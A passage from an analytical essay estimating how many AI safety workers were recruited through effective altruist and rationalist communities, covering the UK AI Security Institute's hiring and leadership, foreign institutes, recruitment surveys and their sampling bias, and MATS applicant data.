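McAleese's 2025 estimate for the institute was 75. Replacing it with 200 would raise the government total in McAleese's tables from 136 to 261, although some of the increase reflects a year's growth. The extra staff include people who run the institute's finances, offices and recruitment. A study that counts them should also count the equivalent staff at nonprofits, or it will exaggerate the government's share of the workforce.

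### Two ways of hiring

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition. The AI Security Institute follows civil service requirements for its policy and operations posts, and the conditions often favour people who already work in or near government. Applicants must meet civil service nationality rules. In its *Strategy Lead* advert, for a post paying £54,415, the institute asks for a deep understanding of how Whitehall works. The deputy director who runs talent and operations had to hold an active security clearance before applying, which excluded most people whose experience comes from campus groups or small nonprofits.

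The AI Security Institute recruits technical staff much as a technology company does. According to its *Careers* page, candidates take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor visas. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary, and staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000.

Many institute staff could earn far more at an AI company. Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that the taskforce couldn't compete on pay but could compete on mission. Low pay probably filters out people who want a safety job mainly for the money, which may favour community recruits, who tend to arrive with strong views about AI risk. But a sense of public service can also persuade people to take a pay cut. The New York Times reported that some staff called their time at the institute a government "tour of duty".

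Many technical hires also bypass open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when the civil service needs them. About 7 per cent of the people who joined the civil service in 2024–25 did so by exception. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute came to rely on these exceptions. In 2024 the institute said that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The commission responded with "class approvals", which cover several exceptional appointments and are granted before the institute has identified the individuals. In return, the institute must interview candidates on technical skill and behaviour, and report its appointments.

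This procedure could favour either outsiders or the old network. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said that name-blind applications and standardised panels can make it harder to spot specialists. Relaxing such rules also makes it easier to hire someone whose work the interviewers already know. Personal networks helped in the early days. In his second report, published by the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". The institute's recruiters now look for people in AI companies, start-ups and other sectors, and the deputy director oversees its presence "in the AI safety community".

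The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of exceptional appointees at or above a civil service director's pay or rank. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people the institute appointed between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. Seven have "engineer" or "engineering" in their job titles, and another is the chief information security officer. Jobs like these are the easiest for outsiders to fill.

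At least two of the 15 had worked on AI risk before they were hired. Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, had been at 80,000 Hours, where he wrote the 2023 estimate of the field's size. Shahar Avin had spent years at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The register lists only names and job titles, so a researcher would have to look up the other 13 individually. It also covers only the best-paid exceptional hires, who may be more experienced than their colleagues.

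Staff on loan can be counted twice. In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined the taskforce on secondment. A count that adds up every organisation's staff could easily include them at both the nonprofit and the taskforce.

### Where its leaders came from

The institute publishes short biographies of its leaders. The table applies the entry-route rule to nine people who have held senior posts there since 2023.

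| Leader | Post | Route into AI safety work | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor, early backer of Anthropic | Unknown |
| Ollie Ilott | Founding director | Moved from the prime minister's office to build the team | Not community-recruited |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, now vice-chair | AI governance research at Oxford, then OpenAI | Community-recruited on the wide list |
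| Yarin Gal | Former research director | Professor of machine learning at Oxford | Unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Former chief scientist | Machine learning at Google, then safety at OpenAI and DeepMind | Unknown |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Neuroscience at Oxford, early collaboration with DeepMind | Not community-recruited |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director until August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Not community-recruited |
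| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Government adviser and start-up founder | Unknown |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | About a decade in government departments | Unknown |

On this coding, the community-recruited share of the leadership is somewhere between 11 and 67 per cent.

Leung entered the field before her previous job, which was leading OpenAI's governance work. She finished a doctoral thesis on AI governance at Oxford in 2019 and worked in the governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded and which had close ties to both communities. A coder using the narrow list might instead record her route into the field as "unknown". In September 2026 she gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

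Beaumont is a clearer case. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had worked in government since 2007, before the term "effective altruism" was coined, and he was already managing AI risks at GCHQ when the institute recruited him.

De Zoete replaced him in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete had been a special adviser in the education department, founded a company that switched customers' household bills, and then advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024. As the prime minister's adviser, he led work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* also lists a fellowship at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, but his government work on AI safety appears to have come first. His published biographies don't explain how he came to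 work on AI in government. Nothing in them connects him to the community, so he may well be an outsider, and the same goes for Burnikell.

The directors have all come from government, while most of the scientific leaders came from AI companies and Oxford. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job adverts reflect the same division. Candidates for director could make up for a lack of AI expertise by showing that they learn quickly, but the *Chief Research Officer* advert, for the scientific co-leader, required a significant body of research in frontier AI.

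Nine leaders are too few to represent 200 staff, and the institute chose them partly because ministers and AI companies would take them seriously. Junior researchers are younger and have had more chance to join a campus AI safety group. For example, Xander Davies, 25, heads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The New York Times introduced him as a computer scientist who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He had also led Harvard's student AI safety group and written about it on LessWrong. The newspaper had no reason to include this, but a researcher who relied on the profile to classify his background would miss the most useful evidence of how he entered the field.

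Other staff seem to have come from outside. Brigit Goebelbecker worked on road safety in East Africa and helped launch a cybersecurity programme in New York before she joined the institute's strategy team. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, announced her as its first chief executive (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Her biography doesn't explain what drew her to AI, so the strict code is "unknown", but her career shows how a government job can bring someone into the wider field. Wallich also left for a safety nonprofit, where he manages a fellowship for new researchers.

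### Institutes in other countries

The American institute is much smaller than the British one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards. McAleese put its staff at ten full-time equivalents in 2025, and The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. The British institute's budget is £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, according to its website.

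The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had advised President Biden on economic policy. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary staff, and employees feared that the cuts would gut the institute. Such cuts fall on the newest staff, whatever their background, which at an institute barely a year old could mean almost everyone. In June the administration dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

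The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 largely by reorganising a directorate that already dealt with AI and digital industry. Lucilla Sioli, a career official who ran the directorate, became the office's head. She is not a community recruit under the rule, because she got the job through a reorganisation. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists, but only one of the office's five original units focused on AI safety. McAleese counted 50 people there. Counting all 140 would add many officials who regulate or promote AI without working on severe risks.

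Japan's institute chose Akiko Murakami, who had worked on language technology at IBM and then run data operations at an insurer. Computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and law professor Catherine Régis direct the main academic research programme of Canada's institute. Papernot was an established security researcher known for studying attacks on machine learning systems, a subject that became part of AI safety. Australia appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had worked on military technology, to set up its institute, according to ABC News (2026). None of the four has an obvious community background, although short biographies would often omit one.

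### Arguments about EA influence

In September 2023, Politico reported that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism were shaping the British government's AI plans. Critics feared that they would shift attention from harms that AI was already causing to speculative catastrophes.

The taskforce's own publications contain evidence of the ties. Its early researchers included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which had received money from Open Philanthropy. By October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four were AI safety nonprofits or start-ups with roots in the community: ARC Evals (now METR), Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. A fifth, the think tank RAND, had also received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI.

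The same publications show many other influences. Three of the advisory board's first seven members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, and one was a family doctor. Only Paul Christiano came from a community nonprofit. The other partners included the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.

The taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms, as a research director in October 2023, but she had left that role by February 2024. Hogarth wrote that she would find other ways to collaborate with the institute, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Summerfield then took charge of research on AI's effects on society, so the institute continued to work on the subject.

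Hogarth responded to the wider worry about outside interests by saying that the taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government, including DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold the stake after he joined. Such rules can deal with shares and salaries, but they were not meant to check whether a team's members share a worldview.

The American dispute was about Christiano. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute. According to its anonymous sources, staff feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity, and objected that managers had rushed the appointment. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety the following month, citing his technical record. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning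 language models and helped develop the technique, now used for most chatbots, of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

The report is good evidence that some staff objected, but anonymous sources can't show how many. Christiano clearly counts as a community recruit, because he was writing about AI alignment on LessWrong and working with MIRI researchers years before he joined OpenAI. That doesn't settle whether he was the right choice. Few people outside the community had comparable experience of alignment research in 2024, so a government that refused to hire anyone with such ties would have had very few candidates.

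A third argument concerns policy fellows, whose salaries come from outside government. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Washington Examiner later made a similar complaint. The funding and placements are on public record, but the allegation that the fellows push their funder's agenda is much harder to prove, and Horizon says it doesn't direct their work once they are placed. Because fellows may not be on an agency's payroll, a payroll count would miss some of the people with the clearest links to community money.

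### Whether governments found new people

Governments hired both newcomers and people already in the field, but for different jobs. The first British research team drew heavily on people who already worked on AI safety, and later senior appointees such as Irving and Hilton also came from the field. Irving's move from DeepMind, like Schulman's to Anthropic, added nobody to the field unless his old employer replaced him with a newcomer.

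Policy, operations and security jobs probably brought in new people. The institute has at least as many staff in these roles as it had technical staff in 2024, and its rules favour candidates with government experience. Hardly any of these staff could have held an AI safety job in government before 2023, because almost none existed. Some will have come through EA careers advice, which has long recommended the civil service, but it would be surprising if most had.

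The hundred or so technical staff are the hardest to judge. The jobs for software engineers suggest that the institute has recruited well beyond the original network, but the careers of Davies, Hilton and Avin show that it also kept hiring people already committed to the subject. A study might therefore find that governments hired mostly from the existing workforce if it counted only technical researchers, but mostly newcomers if it counted all staff.

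Governments also bring people into AI safety without employing them. The British institute's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams, some of which may be new to the subject. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the cluster of organisations around the institute and the Bletchley summit with 12,500 jobs. That figure covers all work on checking AI systems, including ordinary commercial testing, so it is far broader than McAleese's count.

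All 15 appointments on the 2025 register end in 2027. The institute's effect on the workforce will last if the engineers among those appointed then take safety jobs at companies or nonprofits, but not if they return to ordinary software work.

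## What surveys show about how people entered the field

Surveys can show what drew AI safety workers to the subject, which staff lists and registers of appointments seldom do. The surveys that come closest to asking about this found most of their respondents through the effective altruist and rationalist communities or the communities' funders, so they probably overrepresent people who entered the field through those communities.

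### Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey

The most useful survey data come from the team at Coefficient Giving that pays for much of the field's recruitment. The team funds MATS, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal (2026) explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team surveyed people in 2020 and 2023, partly to learn what its grants had achieved.

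The team wanted to survey people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Some may therefore have worked on risks other than AI, such as pandemics, or not yet had a job in the field.

The 2023 survey asked respondents to list, in their own words, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. Answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". The team sorted the answers into categories by hand. These are some of the results from 329 people.

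| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Altogether, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. This figure differs from the community-recruited share because it can miss some community recruits and include people who entered by other routes. Someone who named only Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's writing might not be in the 60 per cent, though the entry-route rule could well count that person as a community recruit. A doctoral student who took up safety because of a supervisor, and later got helpful advice from 80,000 Hours, might list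 both and so be in the 60 per cent without being a community recruit.

The full published table contains 426 mentions, not counting sub-categories twice. If everyone had listed four influences, there would have been 1,316 mentions, so the table covers only about a third of the possible answers. The rest could be influences such as partners and curiosity, or community projects that too few people named to appear in the table.

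Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. Respondents also knew the funder was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but it hasn't published a corrected figure.

Other organisations have cited the result more confidently. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes the respondents as several hundred people in the field, and uses their answers to support its view that AI safety would have grown far less without deliberate field-building. But some respondents had not yet entered the field and were only likely to. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the conclusion, since a fifth of respondents named the organisation.

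An important influence doesn't always change whether someone joins the field, either. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a fellowship and a career grant with starting his career much faster, but thinks he would probably have ended up doing this work anyway. A survey of people's biggest influences will record the fellowship and the grant, but it won't show how large the field would have been without them. Estimating that would also require asking people what they would otherwise have done, which they can only guess.

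Personal histories show how much survey results depend on the wording of the question. Bergal collected several from people who had entered the field in roughly the past five years, and says she chose them to illustrate the influences, not to represent everyone. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14, went to a rationality summer camp a few years later and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore safety work without first being certain about it, and after three internships he took a job at Anthropic. Nanda would count as a community recruit under almost any sensible wording.

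Max Nadeau decided at secondary school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that it mattered how it went, but he didn't know that anyone was working on the problem. At Harvard he met people who were, and a workshop led to a teaching job at a boot camp, an internship and eventually a post at Coefficient Giving. He might not mention the community if a survey asked what had first made him worry about AI, but it would dominate his answer if the survey asked how he got into the work.

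The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before most of the growth in company and government hiring. For the years since, Bergal offers only an impression that far more people got involved through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common for people to encounter AI safety directly. Bergal's job is to watch how people enter the field, so this is some evidence for the popular claim. But a student who encounters AI safety directly may do so through a campus group or online course that Bergal's team funds, and so count as a community recruit on the wide list of organisations but not on the narrow one.

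### Comparing it with the 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran the earlier survey between September and November 2020. It invited 242 people and 217 replied. That response rate, about 90 per cent, is very high for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours, even with a $200 payment.

The response rate can't make up for the way the team chose whom to invite. It asked advisers to nominate people with especially promising careers, and looked for people who already knew EA ideas well or had a strong enough link to the community that detailed questions about it wouldn't seem strange. The team would have been unlikely to invite an engineer who joined DeepMind from a physics department and had never met an effective altruist. This approach made sense for comparing the community's own projects, but it selected people partly on their connection to EA, which a study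 of recruitment needs to measure.

According to Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, the resulting sample had far stronger ties to effective altruism than even the sample for that year's general survey of effective altruists. Some respondents worked on AI, and others on biosecurity, global priorities research or building the effective altruism community. Thirty-nine per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one, so a background like Hobbhahn's was common among people with strong ties to effective altruism.

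Even in this sample, only about 45 to 50 per cent of the influences that people placed in their top four were clearly connected to EA or neighbouring ideas. The others included supportive families and an open-minded temperament. One person's list could easily contain both a parent and a student group, so these figures don't show how many respondents came from outside the community.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the influences that did well on several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups received 65 to 75 per cent of the credit respondents gave all EA groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 per cent, so a good deal of the community's campus recruitment at that time depended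 on four universities.

The 2023 results look broadly similar, with student groups, 80,000 Hours and conferences at the top. But the two surveys can't show whether the community's role grew or shrank. In 2020 respondents chose the factors that had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, while in 2023 they answered a question about their career path. Rose published each influence's share of the credit, while Bergal published the share of respondents who named each one. The team also recruited the two samples differently.

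Even if the two surveys had been perfectly matched, they would contain little information about people who entered after ChatGPT's release, the period that matters here. Together they cover roughly 2015 to 2022, and Rose thinks most of the influences in the 2020 data date from 2015 to 2018. Such surveys also lag behind events, because respondents in 2020 had typically taken two to four years to get from first hearing about EA to doing something that brought them to an adviser's attention. A similar survey in 2026 would only be starting to pick up people who arrived in 2023 and 2024.

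Both surveys also cover mostly people who entered the field. Someone who joined a student group, disliked it and went into finance would not have been in either sample. This gap matters a great deal for judging whether student groups are worth funding, but less for estimating the community-recruited share, which concerns only people who ended up in safety jobs.

### How far a biased sample can mislead

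Suppose that 1,000 people work in AI safety and that the community recruited half of them. A survey reaches 30 per cent of the community recruits, because they read the forum that advertises it, and 10 per cent of everyone else. The sample then contains 150 community recruits and 50 others, so community recruits make up 75 per cent of it, although they are only half of the workforce.

More generally, if the true share of community recruits is *s* and they are *k* times as likely as others to be in the sample, they will make up *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of it. Setting this equal to a survey's result and solving for *s* gives the true share for any assumed *k*.

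| Community share of the sample | True share if *k* = 1 | If *k* = 3 | If *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 47% |

Nobody has measured *k* for any survey of the field. A value of three seems modest for a survey advertised on LessWrong, and ten wouldn't be surprising for one that invites people partly because they know EA ideas. A larger sample doesn't correct the error if *k* stays the same. If the survey in the example had reached 60 per cent of the community recruits and 20 per cent of the others, it would have had 400 respondents and produced the same wrong answer.

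Bias can distort the trend between surveys because it may not stay constant. Suppose the community's true share remains at 50 per cent, but a second survey is advertised more widely, so that *k* drops from 3 to 1.5. The community's share of the sample then falls from 75 per cent to 60, and a reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the field had diversified.

### Who answered AE Studio's survey

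AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers recruited almost entirely through LessWrong and the EA Forum, but the argument over it shows how hard it still is to tell whom a survey has reached. Most respondents were under 30, and roughly 60 per cent had been involved in alignment for less than two years. A number of people who had taken up the subject since early 2022 were therefore still finding the community's websites, whatever had first interested them, but the survey can't show how many others entered the field without ever visiting those sites.

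One reader, who had given up on the survey because they found it long and badly worded, doubted that the sample represented alignment researchers. The reader argued that people who finished it would tend to be junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time, and that many wouldn't be employed full-time as researchers, but admitted that this was speculation.

AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the sample had some funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed the organisations where at least one respondent worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey took about 15 minutes and earned a $40 donation to charity, equivalent to $160 an hour for respondents' time.

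The donation may also have attracted people from outside alignment research. Another reader had filled in the survey after seeing it promoted in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme whose funding was then in doubt. This reader wanted the $40 to go to the camp but wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp was the most popular recipient, with 37 donations. AE Studio pointed out that the camp had publicly appealed for money and that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

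AE Studio's reply is convincing that most respondents were doing alignment research, but that doesn't make the sample representative of the workforce. One respondent is enough to put an employer on the list of employers, so the list doesn't show whether OpenAI supplied one person or twenty. It includes neither a government institute nor Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers of alignment researchers, although respondents could choose not to name their employer. AE Studio also defined eligible researchers as those with current grant funding, which describes someone on a fellowship better than a salaried engineer or a civil servant.

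Survey results can change noticeably depending on who responds. The reader from the camp's chat group found that about 55 per cent of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75 per cent of those who hadn't. If opinions differ this much by experience, entry routes may too. A sample with too many newcomers could then make the community appear to be either fading or thriving, depending on how recent entrants had found the field.

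### Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, the EA grant-maker that supported Hobbhahn's early research, asks applicants how they heard of it. In 2023 someone at the fund skimmed about 200 applications and estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of applicants had heard of it through the EA community, meaning the EA Forum, local groups, events and personal connections. Another 10 to 15 per cent had heard of it through programmes such as MATS, 5 to 10 per cent through LessWrong or 80,000 Hours, and less than 5 per cent through online searches.

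Together, these three groups make up between 65 and 85 per cent of the total. A fund with close ties to the movement should expect a high share of its applicants to come from it, and researchers with a salary from Google or the civil service have little reason to apply. The fund also supports some work outside AI.

Hearing about a grant is also different from entering the field. A machine learning student might start safety research at a professor's suggestion and learn about the fund two years later from a friend in an EA group, in which case the fund would record the friend rather than the professor. A committed effective altruist might find the application form through a search engine, and the fund would record no link to EA. The data are better suited to the fund's own purpose of learning where its applicants come from.

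### Surveys since 2025

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of AI safety staff how they entered the field or whether they consider themselves effective altruists. Several surveys asked AI safety staff about other topics, or asked a different population about recruitment.

For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed people who ran leading organisations in the field. The respondents described the staff they expected to hire, the qualities that were hardest to find and the best ways for applicants to improve their skills. The survey covers what employers want, not how their recruits came to AI safety, though they could probably have said how their last ten did. A manager who wants more experienced outsiders may still end up hiring from MATS.

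In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely a catastrophe was, when human-level AI would probably arrive and how best to use the field's resources. They published answers from 59 people, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers. A critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of like-minded organisations, which he guessed represented about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the event selected for certain views. Another reader said such a gathering could under-represent several groups, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

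The 30 per cent figure is a guess about ideas rather than a count of staff, but the exchange shows that people who know the field well disagree about where its centre is. If the organisers had asked attendees how they entered AI safety, the answers would have described that network, but perhaps not the field as a whole.

The regular survey of effective altruists found in 2024 that some form of outreach had played a part in how just over half of respondents got into effective altruism. Such a survey can help estimate what fraction of effective altruists went into AI safety, but estimating their share of the AI safety workforce would also require data on everyone else who works in the field.

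A better survey would start from employers' staff lists and ask each person when they began paid safety work and which groups, programmes or writings they had encountered before then. It could then ask which of these, if any, had mainly brought them into the work. If 300 of 400 listed people replied, the 100 missing answers would still leave a wide range of possible results, but readers could calculate that range without guessing *k*. Getting the lists would be difficult, because companies that won't publish the size of their safety teams are unlikely to share the names of their members.

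### What people in the field believe

Without such a survey, people rely on impressions. The fullest discussion of these followed a memo by Arden Koehler, web director of 80,000 Hours, arguing that building EA helps AI go well. Koehler wrote it for the Meta Coordination Forum, where other attendees added anonymous notes. One wrote that many of the people they were most excited about in AI safety had come through EA, and that this remained true even after other routes opened up. Another replied that much depended on how excited people were about outsiders at the AI companies, particularly Anthropic.

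The reply points to a weakness in the first comment. People who help run EA organisations are most familiar with researchers who came through those organisations, and may judge them by standards the community taught. A brilliant security engineer with no forum account would therefore have trouble getting onto their lists.

The same problem affects calebp's view that nearly everyone making a top-tier positive contribution to shaping advanced AI has EA-like values. As evidence, calebp named 13 people, including Nanda and Rohin Shah, but chose them from people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum. It is significant that so many influential researchers have some connection to the movement, but a list compiled this way would leave out any equally influential people who had never posted or commented there.

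The commenter titotal objected that the people with the most influence over advanced AI are those who build the models, and that many of them don't have EA-style values. The two were partly talking about different things, since calebp meant people whose influence was good. That makes calebp's claim harder to test, because anyone who thinks EA ideas lead to good decisions will tend to find EA-like people among the best contributors.

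Calebp conceded that effective altruism may have attracted these people in its early days and since lost the ability to attract their successors, which would be consistent with the popular claim. Senior researchers have had the longest time to become influential, so their backgrounds mostly reflect how the field recruited a decade ago. A survey of people in their first safety job would be a better guide to recent change, even if none of them had become influential yet.

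Ben West estimated that EAs made up under 25 per cent of trust and safety teams at frontier companies and over 80 per cent of people on the scrappiest safety projects. He gave these estimates in a different argument, with Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and complained that it steered promising people into the companies. West answered that EAs seemed very disproportionately willing to do the unglamorous work. Elmore replied that, in practice, jobs at the companies still drew people in.

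Elmore and West could both be right. If 60 of 100 community recruits join company safety departments with 300 staff in total, and the other 40 join small projects with 50 staff in total, most of the recruits have gone to the companies, as Elmore fears. But community recruits make up only 20 per cent of the company departments and 80 per cent of the small projects, which is close to West's impressions. They make up about 29 per cent of the whole workforce of 350. If the companies had only 100 safety staff, that share would be 67 per cent. West's figures therefore can't be averaged without knowing how many people work in each place.

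West knows many effective altruists and said the second figure was based on personal experience, so both figures are best read as informed guesses. The difference between the two kinds of employer is more believable than either percentage, because a new project with little money and no reputation depends more than a large company does on people who already care about the problem.

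## Direct hires who first passed through community programmes

In an alumni survey that MATS published in 2024, a former participant reported being about to pause a PhD and join a team at Anthropic led by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Anthropic's staff list would correctly show the student as a direct hire, but the student had already trained at MATS, a programme that Coefficient Giving funds and where Hubinger was a mentor.

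How someone got a particular job can therefore differ from how they entered the field. Some of the people whom companies and governments hire through open adverts were trained by community programmes, and those programmes also admit people who had no earlier contact with effective altruism or the rationalists. A researcher would understate the community-recruited share by treating everyone hired through an open advert as an outsider, and might overstate it by treating every MATS graduate as a product of EA.

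### From a handful of nominees to open applications

For its first programme, in the winter of 2021–22, MATS took nominations from an online AI safety course instead of applications. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact now runs that course. About five people went on to do research, including Ryan Kidd, now the co-executive director of MATS, who described the pilot in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They had all come from a course on AI safety, so MATS can't have introduced any of them to the field.

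By the time of the interview, 446 people had been through MATS. The summer 2026 cohort had about 120 places, and MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, and receive a stipend and free housing. About three-quarters stay for another six months or more. MATS doesn't employ them, so they may not appear on any employer's staff list during that time.

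MATS depends on money from funders close to the community. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants in June 2024, totalling $3,382,029, for two cohorts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, has also funded it.

MATS now advertises well beyond the community. It sponsored the NeurIPS conference and invited applications for summer 2026 on a mailing list for computational linguists. A linguist who saw the message, applied out of curiosity and stayed in the field might never have visited LessWrong. She would still count as a community recruit under the wide list of community organisations, because the programme brought her in, but probably not under the narrow list.

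MATS is a borderline case. In a 2024 discussion of its fifth cohort, MATS acknowledged its obvious associations with "the Berkeley longtermist/rationalist scene" and suggested that these associations might discourage AI governance researchers from becoming mentors. It was considering how to support governance researchers who didn't want to affiliate with those communities.

### Who applies and whom mentors choose

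The fullest data on applicants come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses of how the programme selects fellows, published on a separate website from the programme's own. The table combines figures from two of them, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. Cohort 6 took place in summer 2024 and cohort 10 in summer 2026.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's level | Doctoral level | Women among those who gave a gender |
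|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 44% | 20% | – |
| 7 | 878 | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 36% | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 35% | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 35% | 8% | 31% |

Applications to MATS nearly doubled in two years. The cohort just before that period, in winter 2023–24, had only 429 applicants, so applications grew about fivefold in two and a half years. Transformer reported a much larger rise, twentyfold in three years, but it may have counted differently.

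The education table shows the bachelor's share falling, although the accompanying text says it grew and describes a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials. The doctoral share rose from 20 to 28 per cent between cohorts 6 and 9. It then appears to fall to 8 per cent in cohort 10, but that cohort's figures add up to only 75 per cent. If the missing 25 per cent all belonged at doctoral level, the doctoral share would be 33 per cent, continuing the earlier rise.

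MATS's figures for the people it admitted are more dependable. In winter 2023–24, 28 per cent of the 63 scholars had or were studying for a PhD, and 38 per cent had or were studying for nothing higher than a bachelor's degree. Kidd said in 2026 that about 15 per cent of fellows had finished a PhD, 20 per cent had no bachelor's degree yet, and the median age was 27.

The share of women among applicants rose steadily over four cohorts, although the gender figures omit around 40 per cent of applicants in cohorts 7 and 10. In cohort 10, 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women met the mentors' standard, a gap too small to show that selection favoured men.

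References are the data's closest measure of personal ties. Applicants could name two referees, and an AI system sorted the referees by type of employer. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicted ranking better than having any other type. Mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had one, meaning that at least one mentor's team listed them as someone it wanted, compared with 7.2 per cent of those who didn't. The referees may not have caused the difference, since people who have already worked at a safety organisation also tend to have relevant experience. Among applicants who reached the last stage of the experimental research track, having such a referee predicted success only slightly better than chance.

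Connections help, but most successful applicants had no referee from an AI safety organisation. Of the 189 people mentors ranked, 140 (74 per cent) had none.

Applicants who agreed with MATS about AI risk were also more likely to succeed. The application form asked people to rank several risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made hardly any difference. Like DeepMind's check for mission alignment, the ranking question probably favours community recruits, but an outsider can learn the relevant arguments from a few weeks' reading.

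MATS's advice page, How to get into MATS, recommends that applicants get experience elsewhere in the same network, through research programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS or technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good. But in career profiles that one researcher compiled by hand, only 33 of 218 MATS alumni had done another AI safety fellowship first. The other 185 may still have had earlier contact with the community, because the count left out student groups, forums and careers advice.

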